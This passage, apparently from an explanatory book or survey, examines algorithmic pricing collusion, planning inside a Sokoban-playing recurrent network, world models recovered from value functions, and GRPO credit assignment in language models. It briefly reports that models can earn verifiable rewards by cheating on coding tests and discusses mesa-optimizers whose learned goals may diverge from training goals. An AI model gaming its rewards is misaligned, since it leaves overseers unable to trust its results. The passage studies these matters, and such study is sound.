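This result is harder to reconcile with a working cartel than the response to price rises is. The rival's reaction deters a crude price cut, but a seller that knew its rival's policy could earn considerably more by departing from the usual prices. Calvano and colleagues had concluded that there was "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms". By their measure, both sellers were responding optimally in about half of sessions, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%.

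Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the difference comes mainly from what the two calculations allow. In their reading, the earlier measure changes one choice at a time on the usual path and assumes that the seller then follows its learned policy. A first step that loses money under that assumption can still be worth taking if the seller makes better choices afterwards.

Differences in training explain part of the gap. Most of the audit's pairs trained for a fixed 2 million steps, with restarts, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained theirs until the policies had not changed for 100,000 periods. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs by that stricter rule, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but 10.4% is still a substantial incentive to deviate.

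### Why the sellers don't find it

Q-learning corrects only the entry for the action just taken. Once random choices have almost stopped, a settled pair of programs keeps returning to the same state, or the same few states, and choosing the same prices. The other entries in the table stay as they are, even if they are wrong. In the three-squares example, a program that always took the 0.3 at the door would likewise never learn that the key was worth more.

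Early exploration doesn't solve the problem. In the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues, a seller visited each entry about 20 times on average through random choices alone. But the probability of a random choice after t periods was e^(−0.000004t), so half of these choices came in the first 173,000 periods, when the rival was also choosing at random at least half the time. From those early visits, a seller learned what undercutting earns against a largely random rival, but not what it earns against the policy that the rival eventually learned.

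Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the states outside the usual path as effectively untrained. If they are right, a finer list of prices should make coordination harder, because it spreads the same exploration over more states. When they increased the number of prices from 15 to 100 and kept training at 2 million steps, the index fell from 0.64 to 0.24. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices, though they trained until behaviour settled and measured profits rather than prices.

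Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that sellers can get stuck at a high price without any punishment. In one case, every entry starts at 0 and, by chance, all sellers choose the same high price in every exploratory period. The entries for that price become positive because it earns a profit. The other entries stay at 0, so the sellers keep the high price when exploration ends. They never learn that undercutting would earn them more because they have never tried it. The same can happen with the competitive price, so luck during exploration can decide which price they settle on.

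The proof gives a minimum probability based on this one sequence of choices, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how often it causes high prices. Chica and colleagues also work out which table entries would produce a grim trigger, and show that this could be an equilibrium if future profits are weighted heavily enough.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

In their 2023 article, Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine if the prospect of retaliation keeps prices high, and spurious if prices stay high only because the programs are missing a chance to earn more. They argue that how a program explores can determine which kind it learns.

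The experiment used identical products that cost 1 to make and that customers would buy for up to 2. Some sellers explored at random. Others used optimistic initialization, which means they started with table entries that were much too high. This leads a seller to try many prices without random choices.

Sellers with no memory of past prices settled almost exactly on the lowest price above cost, about 1.07, when they explored at random. With optimistic initialization they settled on much higher prices. Sellers without memory can't punish rivals, so these high prices must be spurious collusion. In a second test the sellers had a memory, but the discount factor was close to zero, so retaliation could hardly matter. Prices were again high with optimistic initialization and competitive with random exploration.

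With random exploration, prices rose only as the discount factor rose, and at high values the sellers earned more than 80% of monopoly profits. This is the best evidence that future reactions help to keep prices up. The audit does not test this effect, because all its pairs used a discount factor of 0.95. The two findings are compatible, since a reaction that makes a simple price cut unprofitable can influence what sellers learn even if it wouldn't stop a more sophisticated deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso themselves call the deterrence incomplete.

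### Sellers with neural networks

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained sellers with neural networks instead of tables, so what a seller learned about one price also affected its estimates for similar prices. The sellers used soft actor-critic, in which one network chooses the price and another estimates the value of each price. It also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, so sellers can keep exploring where the best price is unclear.

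In October 2026 Frick reported results from 100 training runs of 50,000 periods each, whereas Q-learning takes about a million periods. If a period lasts an hour, Frick's runs each cover about six years instead of more than a century. The profit gain in Frick's runs was smaller, about 30% on average.

Frick then froze the policies and forced a one-period price cut. According to the abstract, the cut was unprofitable in 36% of simulations, but in the main text, 36% is the share of individual sellers' deviations that were unprofitable. In these cases, the rival cut its price sharply and then gradually returned to the old level. When the forced cut lasted five periods, 83% of these deviations remained unprofitable.

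In one run that Frick examined in detail, prices could settle at either of two levels. After a small deviation by a seller, they returned to the high level, but after a large one they fell to near the competitive price and stayed there. By contrast, most of the audit's Q-learning pairs returned to the same prices after every disturbance.

The figure of 36% needs care because 41% of deviations were already unprofitable after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. A seller gains nothing by cutting its price from the competitive level, so it can pass the test without having learned to punish. The price paths after a cut are therefore better evidence than the percentage. The profitable deviations typically gained a few hundredths of a percent, but this is an average over 100 periods. A seller that earned 3% more in one period and the same as before in the other 99 would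 show a gain of 0.03%.

Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another policy-gradient method. Sellers trained with it reached profit gains above 80% within about 5,000 periods, but they charged high prices regardless of what the rival did, so a rival could easily have exploited them. In the same market, the learning method can affect both how high prices go and whether the sellers' strategies protect those prices.

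The studies disagree partly because they test different deviations:

| Study | Sellers | Deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning, 15 prices | Cut for one period, then the learned policy | Unprofitable in over 95% of cases |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Q-learning, 1,024 pairs | Cut for one period, then the learned policy | Unprofitable in 92% of pairs |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | The same 1,024 pairs | Best possible sequence of prices | Average gain of 17.5% |
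| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Five pairs trained until stable | Best possible sequence of prices | Average gain of 10.4% |
| Frick | Soft actor-critic | Cut for one period, then the learned policy | Unprofitable in 36% of cases |
| Frick | Those that passed the one-period test | The same cut for five periods | Unprofitable in 83% of cases |

Frick did not calculate the best sequence against each rival or pair the sellers with strangers. Some of the soft actor-critic sellers may have learned a punishment that would pass the audit's tests, but nobody has yet shown that they did.

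### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations as the stations began to use pricing software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reports that margins rose by 28% where two stations competed locally and both adopted the software, but didn't change at stations without a local competitor. According to Frick, margins also didn't change significantly when only one of two competitors adopted it, and the increase took a couple of years to develop.

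If the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations with no competitor should have benefited too, so the pattern suggests that the increase came from how the programs interacted. Margins could have risen because each station's software reacted to price cuts, or because neither program learned that a cut would be profitable. As Calvano and colleagues point out, studies of this kind typically can't identify the mechanism. Firms also rarely disclose how their software works, so the programs may not have used reinforcement learning at all.

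People can also change the outcome. Normann and colleagues let 300 participants compete in the six-price market, and some of them could hand their pricing to the learned rule or take its advice. Many did at first, but others undercut the rule or overrode its recommendations, and its use declined. By the final round, prices were lower than in a group without access to the rule, even though two copies of it would have held the monopoly price.

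Both sides of the dispute agree that Q-learning sellers in the standard simulation charge well above the competitive price. Customers pay about 20% more whether the sellers deter each other or never discover a profitable deviation. The explanation matters more when a regulator chooses a remedy. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) assumes that learned punishments sustain the prices, and proposes to detect and dismantle those punishments. If the audit is right, this may achieve less than expected, because removing the punishments will not by itself lead sellers to discover a profitable deviation they never try.

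Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest disrupting the pairs instead, for example by bringing in new competitors or retraining the programs. In their tests, changing partners removed 80% of the increase in the index. However, those sellers were no longer learning. When Calvano and colleagues changed partners but let the sellers keep learning, the new pairs returned to high prices.

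## Sokoban, where the learned mapping contains a plan

The pricing programs with tables stored only values, but a neural network with a memory can store more. Researchers looked inside such a network playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and found a plan, stored as numbers that record where the program is going to push each box. The network builds up this plan before it acts and revises it when a route turns out to be blocked. It learned to do this by trial and error, without the built-in search that AlphaZero uses.

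In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if that square is free. The player can't pull a box, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box in a corner can never leave it. If the corner isn't a target, the level is lost, although the player can keep pushing the other boxes. The order of moves matters too, because one box may block the only way to another. No known fast method solves every possible level.

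Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 levels. Finishing a level earned 10 points and pushing a box onto a target earned 1. Pushing a box off a target lost 1 point, and every step lost 0.01. Because the loss cancelled the gain, the network couldn't collect points by pushing the same box on and off a target, whereas the bicycle program could by riding in circles. But pushing a box onto any target earned the point, even if the box then blocked the way for the others.

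### A network with time to compute

Guez and colleagues called their network a DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Its memory has the same layout as the board. The version that later researchers studied has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square. To update a square, the network combines the stored numbers for that square and its neighbours with what the current picture shows there. It runs through all three layers three times before each move and keeps the results for the next move. Information can therefore spread across the board, and the network can continue a calculation it began several moves earlier.

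The training was model-free. It used a policy-gradient method, and no part of it rewarded the network for predicting what a push would do.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. A large network without a memory solved 96%, and I2A, a program designed to simulate future moves, solved 84%. The DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained with four. Guez and colleagues then forced trained networks to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised the share solved by about 5% on a harder set of levels. The board didn't change during those steps, so the gain must have come from the extra computation.

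Ordinary search can still do better given enough time. A larger DRC solved 80% of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours.

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour, asking whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. But planning is a particular way of choosing actions, so behaviour is only indirect evidence of it. Researchers who study animals have long faced the same problem.

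### Habits that look like plans

Their standard test is called outcome devaluation. For example, a rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and another lever for pellets of a different flavour. Away from the levers, the experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness. When the rat returns, the levers no longer deliver pellets, so it can't learn that pressing either one leads to anything bad. If it avoids the lever for the flavour paired with illness, it must have remembered which pellets that lever used to deliver. An animal that had learned only how good each lever was would press both equally. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. After long training, animals often change from goal-directed to habitual behaviour.

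Many researchers now use a two-step task instead, which gives them data on hundreds of choices. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, examined how well the task works. In their simplified version, each trial begins with a choice between A and B. A leads to place *a* 80% of the time and to place *b* otherwise, while B does the reverse. One place gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials.

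Suppose the subject chooses A, happens to arrive at *b* and finds a reward there. A simple value learner becomes more likely to repeat A, because a reward followed it. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to *b*. If the planner valued both places at 0.5 before and uses a step size of 0.5, the reward raises the value of *b* to 0.75. The two choices are then worth:

A: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55

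B: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70

Akam and colleagues showed that a model-free program can make the same switch. Their "reward-as-cue" program learns ordinary action values, but its state includes where the last trial ended and whether that trial was rewarded. The program learns a habit for each of the four resulting states, such as "after a reward at *b*, choose B", without storing anything about where A and B lead.

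This program can be distinguished from a planner because only the last trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's choices also depend on earlier trials. A second program keeps a running estimate of which place is currently better and has a fixed response for each possibility, which Akam and colleagues built in instead of training. It earned about as much as the planner, and its choices looked very similar. Statistical model fitting could distinguish the two in simulations of 100,000 trials, but animal experiments usually produce much less data.

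One remedy is to swap the destinations of A and B from time to time, so that "after a reward at *b*, choose B" stops being a good rule. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a later experiment with mice that uses this design. A subject could still solve the task by habit, but its state would also have to track where the choices lead.

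A system's habits can look more like planning when its state is richer. The DRC's memory holds thousands of numbers, so its success at Sokoban and its use of extra time aren't enough to show that it plans.

### Reading future moves from the memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a DRC they had trained for 250 million steps. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted.

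A language model may write out its plan as text, but the DRC has only numbers, so the researchers had to guess what those numbers might represent. They proposed two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The true values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could determine them only after the game.

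The researchers tested this guess with linear probes. A probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for a square, calculates a weighted sum for each of the five possible values, and picks the value with the highest sum. The researchers fitted the weights on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. A formula with only 160 weights can't work out a route, so if it predicts well, the stored numbers must already contain most of the answer. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the contents of the square instead of the stored numbers.

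Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate. In some levels, the predictions first showed a box taking a direct but blocked route, then a longer, open one. In others, they swapped the targets of two boxes. Bush and colleagues take these changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans, but this part of their evidence is a set of examples, not a measurement.

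They also tested the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes worked, the more additional levels the agent could solve after a pause, which suggests that the extra time improves the stored paths. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the benefit of a pause appeared within 70 million steps in another DRC. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, possibly because the network no longer needed the pause to solve the medium levels.

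### Steering the agent onto a longer route

A probe can make accurate predictions from information the network doesn't use. OpenAI could predict attacks on towers from the memory of its Dota 2 program, but this didn't show whether the program compared possible futures. To test whether their agent used the information, Bush and colleagues changed its stored numbers and watched what it did. A probe has 32 weights for each direction, and adding them to the numbers stored for a square pushes the network towards representing that direction there.

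The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target by either a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. At each step, they added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route. Until the agent took the first step of the long route, they also added the weights for that step. They counted a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

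| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights sometimes worked too, since any disturbance can push an agent off its usual route. Their success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's route. The probe weights had a higher average success rate in every layer. The difference is least clear for boxes in the first layer, where the probe weights averaged 56% and the random weights averaged 32% with a standard deviation of 14 points.

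A network could respond in this way without comparing routes if it stored a direction for each square and followed it. But in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probes revealed a new plan along the long route after the change, even though the researchers had marked only the route's first step. Researchers had to examine the network's weights to explain where the rest of the plan came from.

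### How a route grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did this for another DRC. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers, and each channel holds one number for every square on the board. The researchers could read the plan from single channels without a probe. For instance, one channel has high numbers on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right, and another on the squares from which it will push a box down.

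They classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which store future movements of the boxes or the agent. Some cover roughly the next ten moves, while others reach up to about 50 moves ahead. The network needs both if two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

To test the classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recalculate those channels from the picture. The channels could still respond to the board but couldn't store a plan from one move to the next. Doing this to the path channels reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%. The path channels matter more even in equal numbers,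 though the network also needs some of the others.

Changing the path channels also redirected the agent more reliably than changing the numbers through probes. In a test of single moves, changing the box channels made the agent take a different action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. Changing the agent channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

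The network extends its plan using kernels, small grids of weights that it uses to update every square from its neighbours. In the channel for pushing right, one kernel extends a route forwards from a box by passing a high number to the next square on the right, where the box arrives after the push and the agent can push it again. Another kernel extends a route backwards from a target by passing high numbers to the left, because a box often has to arrive from there before the agent can push it further. Other kernels pass numbers between channels for different directions, which lets the route turn a corner.

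Suppose a box is on the first of five squares in a corridor and the target is on the fifth. The agent must push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In an idealised version of the network, the picture produces high numbers on square 1, where the box is, and on square 4, next to the target. One update then completes the plan by extending the route forwards to square 2 and backwards to square 3. Working only forwards from the box would take three updates. The real kernels are less tidy, and many are shifted by a square or two.

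So although the training was model-free, the network learned part of a model. Its kernels encode where a box ends up after a push.

### A dead end and the way out

Taufeeque and colleagues followed the network through a level of 20 by 20 squares in which an obvious route leads to a dead end. The network started one chain of high numbers at the box and another at the target. The chain from the target soon reached a fork where it could go straight or turn. The straight branch received higher numbers because the kernels for straight lines have larger weights than those for turns. Channels for different directions also suppress each other on the same square, so the stronger straight branch temporarily suppressed the turn.

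The chain continued to a wall, turned, and ran into another wall. Wall squares produce strongly negative numbers, which the kernels pass on just as they do positive ones. These negative numbers spread back along the dead end and weakened it. Once the straight branch was weak enough at the fork, it no longer suppressed the turn. The network then extended the turn instead, and it met the chain coming from the box.

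The network then has to turn the box's route into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so the network takes the plan for pushing down, shifts it up by one square, and copies it into a channel for the agent. Other channels pick out the agent's next move and pass it to the output. After the move, the new picture cancels the completed step, and the rest of the plan stays in memory.

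To check this account, the researchers changed the negative numbers at the second wall to positive ones. The network's planned route then went straight through the wall. They repeated the test on squares in 512 levels where part of a plan was about to fade next to a negative number. The change prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% in those for the next few moves. The researchers expected a lower figure there because negative numbers in these channels also help choose between directions.

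This fills the gap in the evidence from the probes. The network forms a possible route, detects that it fails, drops it and tries another, which fits the definition of planning. It sometimes takes extra time to do so. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that the agent often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster during these pauses.

### Why the shorter route usually wins

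During training, this network lost 0.1 points for each step, so a shorter route brought a higher return. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, after which it suppresses the other route. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the numbers along a route don't reflect its length, which suggests that the network doesn't compare the lengths of possible routes.

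They tested this in a level with one route of 13 squares and one of 7. When they wrote both routes into the network's memory with two squares missing from each, the network completed the longer route and chose it. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. The reward favoured short routes, but the network learned to choose whichever route it completes first, which in ordinary levels is nearly always the shorter one.

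Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues warned that this goal might differ from the one used in training, though the difference here is harmless. The network clearly searches for a way to get boxes onto targets, but it is debatable whether a race between two routes amounts to a goal.

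The DRC can plan around a wall it has never seen, but the outcome it plans for is fixed in its weights, so it would fail a version of the devaluation test. Its input shows the board but not the rewards. If a designer made one of the targets worthless, a frozen DRC would receive the same input as before and still push a box there.

### Other networks and other tasks

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more DRCs trained from different random starting weights, so the result doesn't depend on one training run. But all five networks had the same design and played the same game. The design makes this kind of planning easier, because a plan in Sokoban is a path across the board and the DRC's memory is laid out like the board. In the experiments by Guez and colleagues, a network with a similar memory but without this layout solved only 74% of levels, and a simple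 network of that kind did no better when given a pause.

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

The explanation is incomplete even for Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. In levels much larger than those used in training, a long route may fade before its two ends meet. For example, the network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, but it solved them up to 25 by 25 when the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2. The improvement is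 further evidence that they had identified the right mechanism.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in a less orderly task. Their agents search for food and water on a 96-by-96 grid while avoiding predators, and can see only their immediate surroundings. The researchers trained the agents' general-purpose memory with a policy-gradient method and an additional objective of tracking the agent's position. A decoder could use this memory to predict with high accuracy where an agent would be at least 50 to 100 steps later.

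Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this a strong indicator of planning. It is the same type of evidence that Bush and colleagues had from their probes before they changed the network. An agent on its way to a remembered food patch follows a predictable path even if it decides each step by a simple rule. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish planning from such a rule. The additional training may also have made future positions easier to decode. A stronger test would be to change the destination in the agent's memory and see whether the agent goes to the new one.

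### World models hidden in values

The DRC's kernels contain knowledge of how boxes move. Simpler programs can also contain such knowledge without using it. Suppose someone has the finished table of values for the key-and-door example, with γ at 0.9, and knows the states and rewards but not where each step leads. The entry for going left at the start is 0.81. A step with no reward has that value only if it leads to a state worth 0.9, and the only such state is the left square with the key. The same reasoning gives the destination of every other step.

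This works because no two destinations in that small world have the same value. If a second square were also worth 0.9, the entry of 0.81 wouldn't show which square the step leads to. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show that training a program on several goals can resolve the ambiguity. In a corridor of five squares with a goal in the middle, squares 2 and 4 are both one step away and have the same value. With a goal at the right-hand end, square 4 is one step away and square 2 is three, so the values for both goals together are enough to tell the squares apart.

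If actions have uncertain results, the unknowns are the probabilities of the possible next states. The Bellman equation for goal g is:

Q_g(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) (r_g(s′) + γ v_g(s′))

Normally a program knows or samples the probabilities P and works out the values. Letcher and colleagues take the values, rewards and policy as given and solve for P instead. They call this P-learning because it reverses Q-learning. They start with a guess at P and adjust it until the equation holds.

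Each goal provides one equation, and each possible next state adds one unknown. In a finite world where actions have random outcomes, the proof therefore requires at least as many goals as states, with rewards that differ enough to give independent equations. If outcomes are not random, a single goal is enough, provided it gives every possible destination a different value. The recovered model is exact only if the values are exact, but the researchers prove limits on the error when the values are not.

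In experiments, P-learning often needed fewer goals than the proofs require. In FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms, one goal was enough for an almost perfect model when moves had predictable results. Four were enough when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 were enough when the agent could be teleported. For Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the researchers recovered an accurate model from an agent trained on four goals for the arm's position. Using only that model, they then trained close to optimal policies for reaching particular speeds.

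Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result that uses only an agent's choices. Their agent receives a goal as part of its input, and a goal can have several stages, such as reaching one square and then another. For every goal with up to n stages, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine the probability P of each transition with an error of at most:

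√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 if n is 10 and about 0.07 if n is 100.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two ways to succeed. For example, its first action might commit it to succeeding only if a slippery step works more than 60 times in 100 tries, or only if the step works 60 times or fewer. A competent agent will usually choose the more likely one. A researcher can estimate how often the step works by varying the number and noting where the choice changes.

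The theorem applies only if the world is finite and fully visible, its rules stay the same, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Sokoban fails the last of these conditions, because a box in a corner can never come back out. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful follows for agents that are competent only at goals for the next step. The DRC also learned a single goal, not a range of them. The theorem therefore can't explain why the DRC learned how boxes move.

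Neither result shows that an agent plans, because in both cases a separate algorithm extracts the model from the agent. The program with the key and the door has a table from which someone else can work out where every step leads, but the program doesn't work this out itself. The DRC, however, uses what it has learned about how boxes move to extend and prune its routes, running through its three layers three times before every move.

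## Language models, where one grade covers thousands of tokens

Researchers had to decode the Sokoban network's plan from numbers, but a language model can write out its reasoning in words before it answers. It writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. It first learns by predicting the next token in vast amounts of human text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on how this training divides credit. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes about 23,000 tokens on average for a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and training may give all those tokens a single grade.

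In this kind of training, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token. The policy is the model, which gives each possible token a probability. A separate program checks the finished answer and gives the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says such a program can check, among other things, whether an answer is correct, what share of tests a piece of code passes and whether a proof is valid. Researchers call rewards based on these checks verifiable rewards, although a model can still earn them by cheating, as with the coding tests.

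### With a critic and without one

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Frick also used for pricing programs, calculates the advantage using a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the critic estimates the chance that the answer will be correct, given the text so far. If the estimate falls from 60% to 20% after a line of algebra, the drop lowers the advantage of the tokens in that line, even if later tokens lead to a correct answer.

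A critic is expensive. It is typically the same size as the model it helps to train, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and Zhang's survey adds that it is hard to train a critic to give reliable estimates over thousands of tokens. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek introduced a method that does without one, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and training compares each answer's reward r with the others:

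A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are then:

correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73

wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Every token in a correct answer gets 1.73, even if it belongs to a mistake the model later corrected, and every token in a wrong answer gets −0.58, even if it belongs to a correct calculation. With no discount factor, the first token counts as much as the last.

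### Adding up the credit for a phrase

Equal credit for every token doesn't mean that every phrase gains equally, because phrases appear in different answers. The table adds up the advantages for a phrase that appears once in some of the eight answers:

| Answers containing the phrase | Total credit |
|---|---|
| All eight | 2 × 1.732 − 6 × 0.577 ≈ 0 |
| One correct, three wrong | 1.732 − 3 × 0.577 ≈ 0 |
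| Both correct, one wrong | 2 × 1.732 − 0.577 ≈ 2.9 |

If a share p of all the answers is correct, and a share q of those containing the phrase, the average credit per use is:

(q − p) / √(p(1 − p))

In the last row q is 2/3 and p is 1/4, which gives 0.96 per use, or 2.9 for three uses. A phrase gains if the answers that contain it are correct more often than the rest of the group.

Training could make the phrase "Let's try a different approach" more likely if answers in which the model changes course succeed more often. This can happen even though nothing rewards the phrase directly and the model may not find the solution until thousands of tokens later. But the credit measures only an association. "The result checks out" would also become more likely if the model mostly wrote it after solving the problem, when the phrase could no longer affect the result.

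Minsky's objection to equal credit is weaker for language models than for Friedberg's program-writing system. A language model's choice depends on all the text before it, so training can make a change of approach more likely after a failed attempt without making it more likely everywhere. The model also starts with a great deal of knowledge from human text, so it can already solve some problems in a few attempts, whereas Friedberg's system had to find working programs from scratch.

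The totals in the table leave out, among other things, the effect of answer length. *Hierarchical Credit Assignment for RLVR on Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Geometry* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GRPO that also divides each answer's contribution by its length. If the correct answers are twice as long as the wrong ones, each token in a correct answer counts half as much as a token in a wrong one. On the table's scale, the total for a phrase that appears in every answer then falls from 0 to −1.7, and the total of 2.9 falls to about 1.2. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that averages over all the tokens in the group, which removes this effect of length.

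The same credit can also have different effects on different tokens. If a token already has a probability of 99%, training can hardly make it more likely. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) notes that GRPO produces larger changes for tokens with low probabilities. Much of the learning therefore happens where several tokens were plausible, which may include the points that determine the approach.

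GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO therefore can't learn from the hardest problems, where all the attempts fail. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

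### Self-checking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported on DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It had trained the model by applying GRPO directly to a base model, which is trained only to predict text, without first training it on worked examples of long reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since, explains that the rewards came from fixed rules. They depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was in the required format.

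*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the success rate of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and reached 86.7% with majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to reconsider what it had written, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that such passages often contain "wait" or "alternatively".

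DeepSeek didn't reward checking itself, but giving every token in an answer equal credit can explain why checking became more common. If answers with a check were correct more often than the others, training would have made every token of the check more likely. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies found checking and backtracking in base models too, so reinforcement learning didn't have to create the behaviour. The paper's own base model wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per answer to AIME problems before reinforcement learning and about 5.7 times after it.

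The rewards also didn't depend on whether people could follow the reasoning, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero's successor first on thousands of examples of more readable reasoning, and later also rewarding it for keeping to one language.

### Which tokens are planning?

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained this way first become reliable at routine steps and then improve mainly by planning better. To test this, they had to separate planning from the rest of the text.

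Wang and colleagues collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions and grouped phrases with similar meanings. For each group, they counted the solutions that contained at least one of its phrases, and kept the top 20% of groups. The resulting list includes "let's try a different angle" and "this isn't leading anywhere". They call a token a planning token if it belongs to a phrase on the list, and an execution token if it doesn't.

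They then followed eight models through training. In the first phase, the models quickly became more certain about execution tokens, such as those in calculations. In the second, the planning phrases became more varied, while answers grew longer and more accurate. Wang and colleagues measured variety by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of planning phrases that are of type i. If a model uses four phrases equally often, H is 2 bits. If it uses one of them 85% of the time and each of the others 5%, H is 0.85 bits.

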